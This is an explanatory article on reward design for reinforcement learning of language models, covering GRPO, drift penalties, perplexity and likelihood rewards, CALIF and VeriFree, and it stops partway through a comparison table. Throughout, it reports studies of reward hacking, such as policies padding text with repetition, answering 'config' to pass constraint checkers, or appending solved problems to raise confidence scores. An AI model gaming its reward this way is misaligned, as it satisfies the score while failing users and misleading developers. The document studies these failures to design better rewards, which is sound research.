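# Reward signals for open-ended language tasks: perplexity, step-by-step rewards and language-model judges

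## How reinforcement learning scores text, and what open-ended tasks lack

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can predict text and follow instructions. The model writes a response to a request, some procedure turns the response into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. For an arithmetic problem, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the right one. A short story, a piece of advice or a long explanation has no single right answer, so developers mostly take the reward either from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text or from a second language model that acts as a judge.

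Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. A language model's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes. At each step the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities, so it can give many different responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how training a language model differs from the usual textbook case of a robot or a game: the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response usually counts as one action, and the episode ends when the response does.

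### One training step

Take the prompt "Write a story of about 500 words on the theme of homesickness". A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the policy write several responses to the same prompt. A scoring procedure gives each response a reward. The algorithm then converts each reward into a *group-relative advantage*, which measures how far the response stands above or below the others:

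$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the policy writes four stories, with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean is 0.55. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25.

| Story | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
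|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.35 | −1.4 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| D | 0.9 | +0.35 | +1.4 |

The update makes the tokens of stories C and D more probable and those of A and B less probable, in proportion to the advantage. An advantage of zero changes nothing. The advantage depends only on how a story compares with the others in its group, so in a stronger group, story C with the same 0.6 would have fallen below the mean and become less probable.

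If all four stories receive the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds however many of the responses were wrong. Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) define the result as zero, reasoning that such prompts are too hard or too easy for the current policy.

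Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in reward count as much as large ones. If the four rewards were ten times closer together, at 0.52, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59, the standard deviation would also be ten times smaller, and the advantages would be the same as before. When a scorer's rewards vary by a few hundredths for no good reason, as they may with stories, the division amplifies that noise. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write short fiction, uses a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Story D's advantage would then be 0.35 with the first set of rewards and 0.035 with the second.

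Real runs use larger groups. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions for every update, 512 in all. To save time, it generated 8,192 responses at once and spread them over 16 updates, so by the last update the policy differed from the version that had written the responses. GRPO corrects for this difference using the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. It also limits how much an update can gain by moving that ratio far from 1.

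### The penalty for drift

Nothing in the advantage keeps the policy writing ordinary, readable text. Developers therefore keep a *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

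where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A larger weight $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and a smaller one, as Lambert puts it, gives the optimiser more freedom to chase reward.

*DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token. If the policy gives a token probability $p$ and the reference policy gives it $q$, the estimate is $q/p - \log(q/p) - 1$, with the natural logarithm. It is zero when $p = q$. With $p = 0.5$, the estimate is about 0.19 when $q = 0.25$ and about 1.40 when $q = 0.05$. The weight on the divergence is usually small, at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

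The reference policy is different from the slightly older version of the policy that wrote the current batch of responses. That older version changes every few updates and is used only to correct the probability ratio. The reference policy stays fixed for much longer, though not always for the whole run. DeepSeek-AI replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift from a fairly recent copy. The penalty also doesn't measure quality, so a story with fresh, surprising phrasing is penalized for its distance from the reference policy just as a garbled one is.

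### Outcome rewards and intermediate rewards

Each of the four stories above received a single score after its last word, which is called an *outcome reward*. GRPO gives the resulting advantage to every token in the response, regardless of what each token contributed, as *FIPO* (2026) notes. If a story has a good opening and a bad ending, the update pushes both in the same direction.

An *intermediate reward*, also called a step reward, scores part of a response before the response is finished. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for mathematics in which a separate model scores each reasoning step. The algorithm subtracts the mean of all the step scores in the group and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. If a solution has three steps with normalised scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9, tokens in the first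 step receive 1.2, tokens in the second 0.7 and tokens in the third 0.9. This feedback can vary along the response, but the developer must decide what counts as a step and find something that can score unfinished work. A worked solution divides into steps fairly naturally, while a story might be divided at each paragraph, or between a plan and the text that follows it.

### Why exact match fails for a story

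A task has a checkable answer when a fixed procedure can decide whether a response is correct. The simplest procedure is exact match, in which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a *reference answer* that someone wrote or approved in advance. For code, the checking program runs tests instead. Su and colleagues observe that such checks work best when the answer has a fixed, easily matched form, such as a number or a multiple-choice option.

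Many exam questions do not have answers that a rule can check. In the questions that Su and colleagues examined, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions from many subjects had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. The others still have correct answers, but an expert's answer may run to several sentences, and a student can express the same content in other words.

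Responses to an open-ended task can differ in content and all be good. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success on such tasks as ambiguous, because there may be several valid ways to fulfil a request, and multidimensional, because a response may satisfy some parts of the request and miss others. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) attributes the difficulty of designing rewards for storytelling to the lack of a ground-truth answer. Open-ended generation makes up 56.4% of real use of language models, according to a figure from Chatterji and colleagues that Motwani and colleagues cite.

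For the homesickness prompt, a developer might store one excellent story as the reference answer, about a student abroad who keeps her watch on the time at home. The policy then writes four stories, including one about a retired sailor who cannot sleep without the sound of an engine and another about a child who hides her grandmother's bread in a drawer. Exact match gives all four a reward of 0 because none reproduces the stored text word for word. All four advantages are therefore 0, and the policy learns nothing, however good or bad the stories are. If the policy happened to produce the stored story, training would push it towards reciting that one text.

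Looser rules accept more stories but don't measure quality any better. A program can check that a story is about 500 words long or contains the word "home", but that word also appears in texts that have nothing to do with homesickness. Su and colleagues use Jaccard similarity as one of their rule-based rewards, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. On the homesickness prompt, that measure would score stories with watches and time zones higher than the story about the bread. Fixed checks can still enforce the explicit constraints in a request, such as the length limit, but they don't measure whether the story is good.

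### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A call centre wants satisfied customers, but satisfaction is hard to observe, so managers pay staff by the number of calls they close in an hour. At first this number tracks good service quite well, because skilled staff solve problems faster. Then some staff discover that hanging up on difficult callers also closes calls, and the number rises while the service gets worse.

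Calls closed per hour is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score used in place of the quality one wants. Hanging up is *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy without raising the quality it stands for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect this to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write $r^*(x, y)$ for what the developers want from response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x, y)$ for the score that training uses. Their definition of reward hacking requires $r^*$ to fall while $\tilde{r}$ rises. Motwani and colleagues use the term more loosely, for shortcuts that raise the proxy and leave true quality unchanged. The looser sense suits stories better, because a training run has also failed if reward rises for a thousand steps and the writing stays the same.

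A language model can hack its reward without any intent to cheat. Suppose the scorer for the homesickness stories tends to score stories with many similes slightly higher. Those stories will have higher advantages on average, so each update will make similes a little more probable, and after enough updates every sentence may contain one. In the stories used to test the scorer, those with more similes may really have been better written. Wang and colleagues argue that the proxy and quality typically agree early in training, but that strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the scorer's own training data, where the two no longer agree.

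Fixed checks are also proxies, because exact match gives full reward to a correct final number even if it came from a guess or invented reasoning. Developers still tend to trust them more than learned scorers. DeepSeek-AI used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and used reward models, which are networks trained to predict preferences, for general requests. In the last stage of training, it used the preference scores only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer exposure may lead to reward hacking. The drift penalty serves the same purpose by limiting how far the policy can change to raise a flawed score, though it doesn't correct the score itself.

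### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model already attaches a number to any text, namely the probability that it would produce that text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms and add:

$$\log p(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

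This is the *log-likelihood* in its summed form. Dividing it by $N$ gives the average log-likelihood per token. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative average:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Take the sentence "She missed her home town", count each word as one token, and suppose a model assigns these probabilities:

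| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.125 | −2.08 |
| missed | 0.125 | −2.08 |
| her | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| home | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| town | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The summed log-likelihood is −6.93, the average is −1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

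The sum and the average behave differently as rewards. A ten-token text with the same average has a summed log-likelihood of −13.86 but still a perplexity of 4. A reward based on the sum therefore falls with every extra word, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give this dependence on length as the reason for normalising. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. In their example, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 3 under a model that gives three colours equal probability, and 1.89 under one that gives red a probability of 0.8. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that perplexity also depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, so perplexities from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

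Methods that turn likelihood into a reward differ in which text they score. The most direct choice is to score the policy's own response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by its log-probability, $\log p(y \mid x)$. For example, the policy writes a story about homesickness, and a model computes how probable that story is given the prompt. This model may be the policy itself or the reference policy.

Other methods score a known good reference answer $a$ instead of the response's own wording. The policy first writes some reasoning $z$, such as a plan for the story. The scoring model then reads the prompt $x$, the plan and the stored story about the student and her watch. The reward is the log-likelihood of the stored story given the prompt and plan, $\log p(a \mid x, z)$, so it is higher when the plan makes the story easier to predict.

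The same measurement can be repeated after each reasoning step $k$, as $\log p(a \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_k)$. The change from one step to the next is an intermediate reward. If a line of the plan lowers the stored story's perplexity from 4 to 3.6, the average log-likelihood per token rises by about 0.11, and that line is rewarded for the increase. A line that makes the stored story harder to predict receives a negative reward.

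## Rewarding a model for text it finds likely

The simplest likelihood reward is the average log-likelihood of the policy's own response, given the prompt. It needs no reference answer or judge, and a model can compute it in one pass over the finished text. It is somewhat informative about quality, because a competent model gives garbled or off-topic sentences low probabilities. But a policy trained to increase this average can do so by writing text that nobody would want to read.

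### Repeating a sentence

Suppose the policy writes a 20-token sentence about homesickness, and the scoring model gives each token a probability of 0.25, so the perplexity is 4. The policy then repeats the sentence four more times. A language model predicts a sentence much more easily when it directly follows a copy of itself, so suppose each of the 80 repeated tokens has a probability of 0.95.

| Text | Tokens | Summed log-likelihood | Average per token | Perplexity |
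|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence once | 20 | −27.7 | −1.39 | 4.00 |
| Sentence five times | 100 | −31.8 | −0.32 | 1.37 |
| Sentence fifty times | 1,000 | −78.0 | −0.08 | 1.08 |

Perplexity falls to about 1.37 with five extra copies and keeps falling towards 1.05 as more are added, although the copies tell a reader nothing new. This is *likelihood inflation*, a kind of reward hacking in which the policy raises a likelihood reward by writing more predictable text, often repetition.

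A reward based on the summed log-likelihood falls with every extra token, so it favours one sentence over five copies of it, and a two-word reply over either. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tested both the sum and the per-token average on mathematics problems. When they rewarded the sum, the responses of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, quickly shrank and its accuracy dropped. When they rewarded the average, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote overly long responses and training became unstable. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewarding the product of the token probabilities also made a different model's answers too brief, while rewarding the average of their logarithms led it to pad answers with repeated text.

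### Probable text and good text

Researchers had met this problem earlier in decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. One method, beam search, looks for the most probable text by keeping several promising partial texts at each step. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that such methods produce text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. They compared machine and human text on likelihood, diversity and repetition, and found that human text was not the most probable. They concluded that maximising probability is the wrong aim for open-ended writing, and proposed drawing each token at random from the small set of tokens that holds most of the probability.

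In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate the quality of 100 sentences that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had generated at widely different likelihoods. Ratings rose with the summed log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they named the *likelihood trap*. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation about the team's players had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that mostly copied the prompt had −14. Sentences above −58 made up less than 0.5% of what the model would produce by ordinary sampling, so a user would rarely see one, but a policy rewarded for likelihood moves towards them with every update.

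The probabilities themselves are part of the problem. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard training leaves a model giving too much probability to repeats and frequent words, compared with human text. A reward computed from those probabilities overvalues them too. Aiming for a human-like perplexity instead of the lowest possible one doesn't guarantee quality either, since *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes a sampling method that produces poor text with the same perplexity as human text.

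A short derivation connects decoding with reinforcement learning. For the training objective with a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy has a known form, which He and colleagues use in their analysis:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reward is the summed log-likelihood under the reference policy, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, this becomes

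$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, the weight used in *DeepSeek-R1*, the exponent is 1,001. If one response starts out 1% more probable than another, it ends up about 21,000 times as probable. Nearly all the probability goes to the single most likely response, which is the text that beam search looks for. In practice, training stops well short of this end point, but its updates move the model toward it.

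### What a constraint checker leaves out

Likelihood looks more useful as a supplement to another reward. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with constraints that a program can check, such as explaining relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The usual training reward is the fraction of constraints that the response satisfies, which doesn't measure whether the response answers the request. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation and replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The reply satisfied the constraint, but three judge models rated its quality 2.00 out of 10 on average. Without the constraint, the model's answer scored 9.33.

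Yoon and colleagues trained models on this reward in five settings, using 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The settings were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a written reasoning phase, and Tülu 3 8B. They measured constraint satisfaction from 0 to 100 on IFBench, a benchmark of such prompts, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the quality of responses, meaning how well they answered the request, from 1 to 10. Averaged over the five settings, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. When asked to define four musical forms in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points, a trained model gave only the four names, separated by the marks. When told to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, it answered "config". Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had satisfied the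 constraints before training.

Bayes' rule suggests what is missing. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The reward uses the checker in place of the first term, the chance that the response satisfies the constraints, but has no substitute for the second, the likelihood of the response given the request alone. In the trained models, both that likelihood and quality had fallen.

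### Adding the likelihood back

Yoon and colleagues first tried the obvious repair on Qwen3-1.7B. If $v$ is the checker's reward and $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood of the response under the reference policy, given only the request, the new reward was

$$r = v + 0.1\, e^{\ell} \quad \text{if } v > 0, \qquad r = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The term $e^{\ell}$ is one divided by the perplexity, so the bonus lies between 0 and 0.1 and grows as the text becomes more predictable. Average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68 during training, while quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Training the same model with the checker alone lowered quality to 2.16, so adding the bonus made the result slightly worse. Average response length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The share of adjacent token pairs that were distinct fell from 0.713 to 0.177, which means most pairs in a response repeated an earlier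 one. The policy had learned to increase the bonus by repeating text, as in the example above.

The bonus had this effect although it was tiny. A log-likelihood of −1.50 earns about 0.022 and one of −0.68 about 0.051, while the checker reward can be as high as 1. The group-relative advantage may explain the effect. When every response to a prompt satisfies the prompt's constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences.

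### A bonus between two bounds

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose is called CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. Before training, the reference policy writes two responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Scoring both given the request alone yields two average log-likelihoods, $\ell_0$ for the constrained response and $\ell_1$ for the unconstrained one. These become the lower and upper bounds:

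$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is a fixed 0.1. A response below the lower bound keeps its checker reward but gets no bonus, because it may answer the request worse than the model did before training. A response above the upper bound gets no reward, even if it satisfies every constraint. If $\ell_0$ happens to exceed $\ell_1$, no response earns the bonus and only the upper cutoff applies.

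Suppose the bounds are −1.8 and −1.1, and three responses all satisfy their constraints. A bare list of keywords has an average log-likelihood of −5.0 and receives a reward of 1. The homesickness sentence, at −1.39, receives 1.1, and five copies of that sentence, at −0.32, receive 0. The bonus is constant between the bounds, so making an acceptable response more predictable doesn't increase its reward. An earlier decoder by Zhang and colleagues also used an upper limit, discarding every text whose likelihood was above the turning point in the human ratings.

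Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, while quality went from 4.51 to 4.59. The checker alone raised constraint satisfaction more than twice as much, but many of its gains came from answers like "config". When a model failed the constraints before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checker alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. On three further benchmarks, which use written criteria for both the content and the form of an answer, CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and the checker alone did so in 14.

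The bounds prevent opposite failures, as runs on Qwen3-1.7B with one of them removed make clear:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
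| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, terse and improbable responses also earn the bonus, and the result resembles training on the checker alone. Without the upper bound, responses grow longer and more predictable, and quality slips. The exact position of the bounds matters less. When Yoon and colleagues re-estimated the bounds from eight responses of each kind and tried a narrower and a wider region, quality stayed at 4.04 and 4.00.

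In the same model, raising the drift penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.05 with the checker as reward also brought quality back to 3.98, but it removed nearly all the benefit of training. Constraint satisfaction reached only 23.00, against 28.78 with CALIF. The penalty discourages even changes that help the policy satisfy constraints, while CALIF lets the policy change as long as the response remains about as likely, given the request, as the reference policy's own answers.

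This evidence supports using likelihood as a safeguard alongside another reward. CALIF preserved quality but hardly raised it, and it relies on the reference policy already answering the request well. It also adds a bonus only when the checker has given a positive reward, so it would add none for a short-story prompt with no checkable constraints.

### Comparison with judge bonuses

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood test with a judge. A response with a positive checker reward received the same 0.1 if the judge scored it above the judge's average on the training data. The judge was either the untrained policy or Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model.

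| Model | Source of bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Likelihood bounds | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Untrained policy as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Likelihood bounds | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Untrained policy as judge | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

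Training with the larger judge produced the highest quality scores for both models, but the comparison favours it. The training judges used the same prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol later used to measure quality, with the same criteria of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, so a policy trained on those criteria should score well. The three benchmarks with written criteria are a fairer test, and the likelihood bounds came first on all nine of their measures for Tülu 3 8B and on six of nine for Qwen3-4B. Those results also depend largely on judge models, which may favour predictable text and so give a method built on likelihood scores that are too high.

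The likelihood method uses fewer computing resources than a language-model judge. It reuses the reference policy that the drift penalty already requires and adds at most one pass over each response. A judge has to generate a score for each response, and a larger judge also takes up memory.

### Rewarding confidence and low entropy

A related group of rewards measures how concentrated the policy's next-token probabilities are, regardless of which token it then writes. *Entropy*, $-\sum p \log p$, measures how spread out the probabilities are, and these methods reward low entropy. *Self-certainty* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally probable, to the policy's distribution, averaged over the response. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.39 and a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01,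 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. The average log-likelihood of the policy's own response, which researchers often call trajectory-level entropy, belongs to the same group.

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as its only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving it any answers, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training with the correct answers raised it to 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a test of programming, the Intuitor model improved from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the model trained on correct answers fell to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues argue that self-certainty is less prone than entropy or perplexity to favour long text. When they rewarded low entropy in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself, the model came to produce the same character whatever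 the prompt.

Training stability also depended on which model computed the score. Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with either the current policy or a frozen copy of the starting model. With the frozen copy, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the score, but accuracy collapsed. When the scorer changed along with the policy, training stayed stable over the lengths they tried.

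Later work found that stability hard to reproduce. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same problems with the same reward, still computed from the changing policy. MATH500 accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in 20 steps and then sank to 45.4% by step 80. They also used the average log-likelihood of the policy's own text as the only reward, with these MATH500 results in per cent:

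| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | collapsed | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 49.4 | collapsed |

The model with extra mathematics training kept improving, and the one already trained to follow instructions got worse from the start. The others gained early or failed outright. Much of the early gain seems to come from better formatting. In a breakdown of 496 responses from Qwen2.5-3B, 67 had the wrong format at the start and 3 after 20 steps. The number with the right answer, in any format, hardly changed, from 291 to 289. By step 40 it was 261 (the paper's total of 235 doesn't match its own breakdown). The model also used fewer words such as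 "but", "wait" and "however", which often mark the points where it reconsiders its reasoning. Its confidence is usually low at those points, so rewarding confidence discourages reconsideration. At first this helps, because the model no longer goes back and forth until it reaches its length limit, but later it stops the model from catching its mistakes.

He and colleagues call the underlying process sharpening, meaning that training strengthens the preferences the model started with. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-likelihood as the reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In only 3 did its answer change from right to wrong or the reverse. Such rewards therefore help when the answers a model already favours are mostly correct, but otherwise they reinforce its errors.

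The amount of training data also affects whether training stays stable. He and colleagues rewarded agreement with the most common answer in each group, a related signal that works only when a program can compare final answers. In runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. With a large dataset, even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, while a large one changes it everywhere. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that collapse becomes worse with more training problems and with higher entropy in the starting model. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every problem. A bonus for variety across the batch reduced one shared drift in the answers, but another developed and accuracy still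 suffered.

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a researcher can see accuracy fall while the reward rises. The closest to an open-ended test is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares responses to general requests. Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's win rate on it from 3.72% to 7.10%. Training on correct mathematics answers raised it to 6.91%, so most of the gain probably came from learning to respond to requests at all. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-7B, at 12.76% against 8.52%. Both models had trained only on mathematics problems, so these results don't show how self-certainty would affect a policy that trains on stories or advice.

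## Rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer likely

A policy can assign as high a probability to a wrong answer as to a right one. If reasoning is rewarded for how probable it makes the reference answer, the score depends on an answer known to be good, and nobody has to write a checker or run a judge.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. It handles each question in four steps:

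1. The policy reads the question $x$ and writes reasoning $z$, stopping where its final answer would begin.
2. The training program attaches the reference answer $a$ to the end of the reasoning.
3. The policy reads the combined text in one pass and assigns a probability to each token of $a$.
4. The product of these probabilities, $\pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$, becomes the reward for the reasoning.

Suppose the reference answer to a word problem is 6. The policy may give "6" a probability of 0.9 after reasoning that arrives at six, but only 0.02 after a mistake that leads to seven. The first piece of reasoning gets a much higher reward, even though the policy wrote no final answer in either case.

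The exact position of the split between reasoning and answer matters, because a tokeniser may merge a punctuation mark with the characters next to it. Zhou and colleagues end the reasoning just before the closing bracket of the tag that introduces the answer. When they split the text after the bracket instead, training became unstable.

### Why this equals exact match on average

Let $\hat a$ be the final answer that the policy would have drawn after reasoning $z$. An exact-match reward is 1 if $\hat a = a$ and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, its expected value is

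$$\sum_{\hat a} \pi_\theta(\hat a \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat a = a] = \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

because every term of the sum is zero except the one for the reference answer. If the reference answer is the only correct string, VeriFree's reward is therefore the exact-match reward averaged over all the answers the policy might have given.

Exact match adds the luck of a single draw. Write $p$ for $\pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$. The variance of the exact-match reward has two parts:

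$$\text{Var}(\text{exact match}) = \text{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

The first part comes from differences between pieces of reasoning, and the second, which VeriFree doesn't have, comes from drawing the final answer. If two pieces of reasoning have $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.6$, VeriFree always ranks the one with $p = 0.6$ higher. If the policy draws one answer after each, exact match ranks that one higher 42% of the time, ranks it lower 12% of the time and ties them otherwise. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters, is also never larger under VeriFree than under exact match.

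Each update also trains the policy to produce the reference answer after its reasoning, with a weight of $p$. Two earlier likelihood methods use a weight of 1, however bad the reasoning was. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this fixed weight teaches the model to ignore its own reasoning, because even when the reasoning mistakenly arrives at 7 apples, the update still pushes the model at full weight to answer 6.

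They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. In a comparison run, a small language model trained for the purpose checked whether each answer matched the reference. The figures are accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Model verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
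| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

The two methods perform about equally, and VeriFree doesn't need a second model in memory. The comparison run's reward also penalized wrong formatting and answers of the wrong length, so the verifier's verdicts aren't the only difference between the runs.

The equality with exact match no longer holds when a question has several correct strings. If the reference answer is 8/5, reasoning that leads the policy to write 1.6 earns little. Zhou and colleagues collected other correct forms of the answers in a mathematics dataset and trained Qwen3-1.7B with and without them. The extra forms helped slightly, and the team calls the reliance on one string a minor limitation. It may matter more for explanations, which can be written in far more ways than a number.

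### Product, geometric mean or arithmetic mean

VeriFree's training data contained only answers of fewer than seven tokens. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, and a single improbable token can bring it close to zero. Suppose the reference answer is "faster heart beat", but after sound reasoning the policy's most likely answer is "faster heart rate". If the policy gives the three words of the reference answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, their product is about 0.008.

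| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

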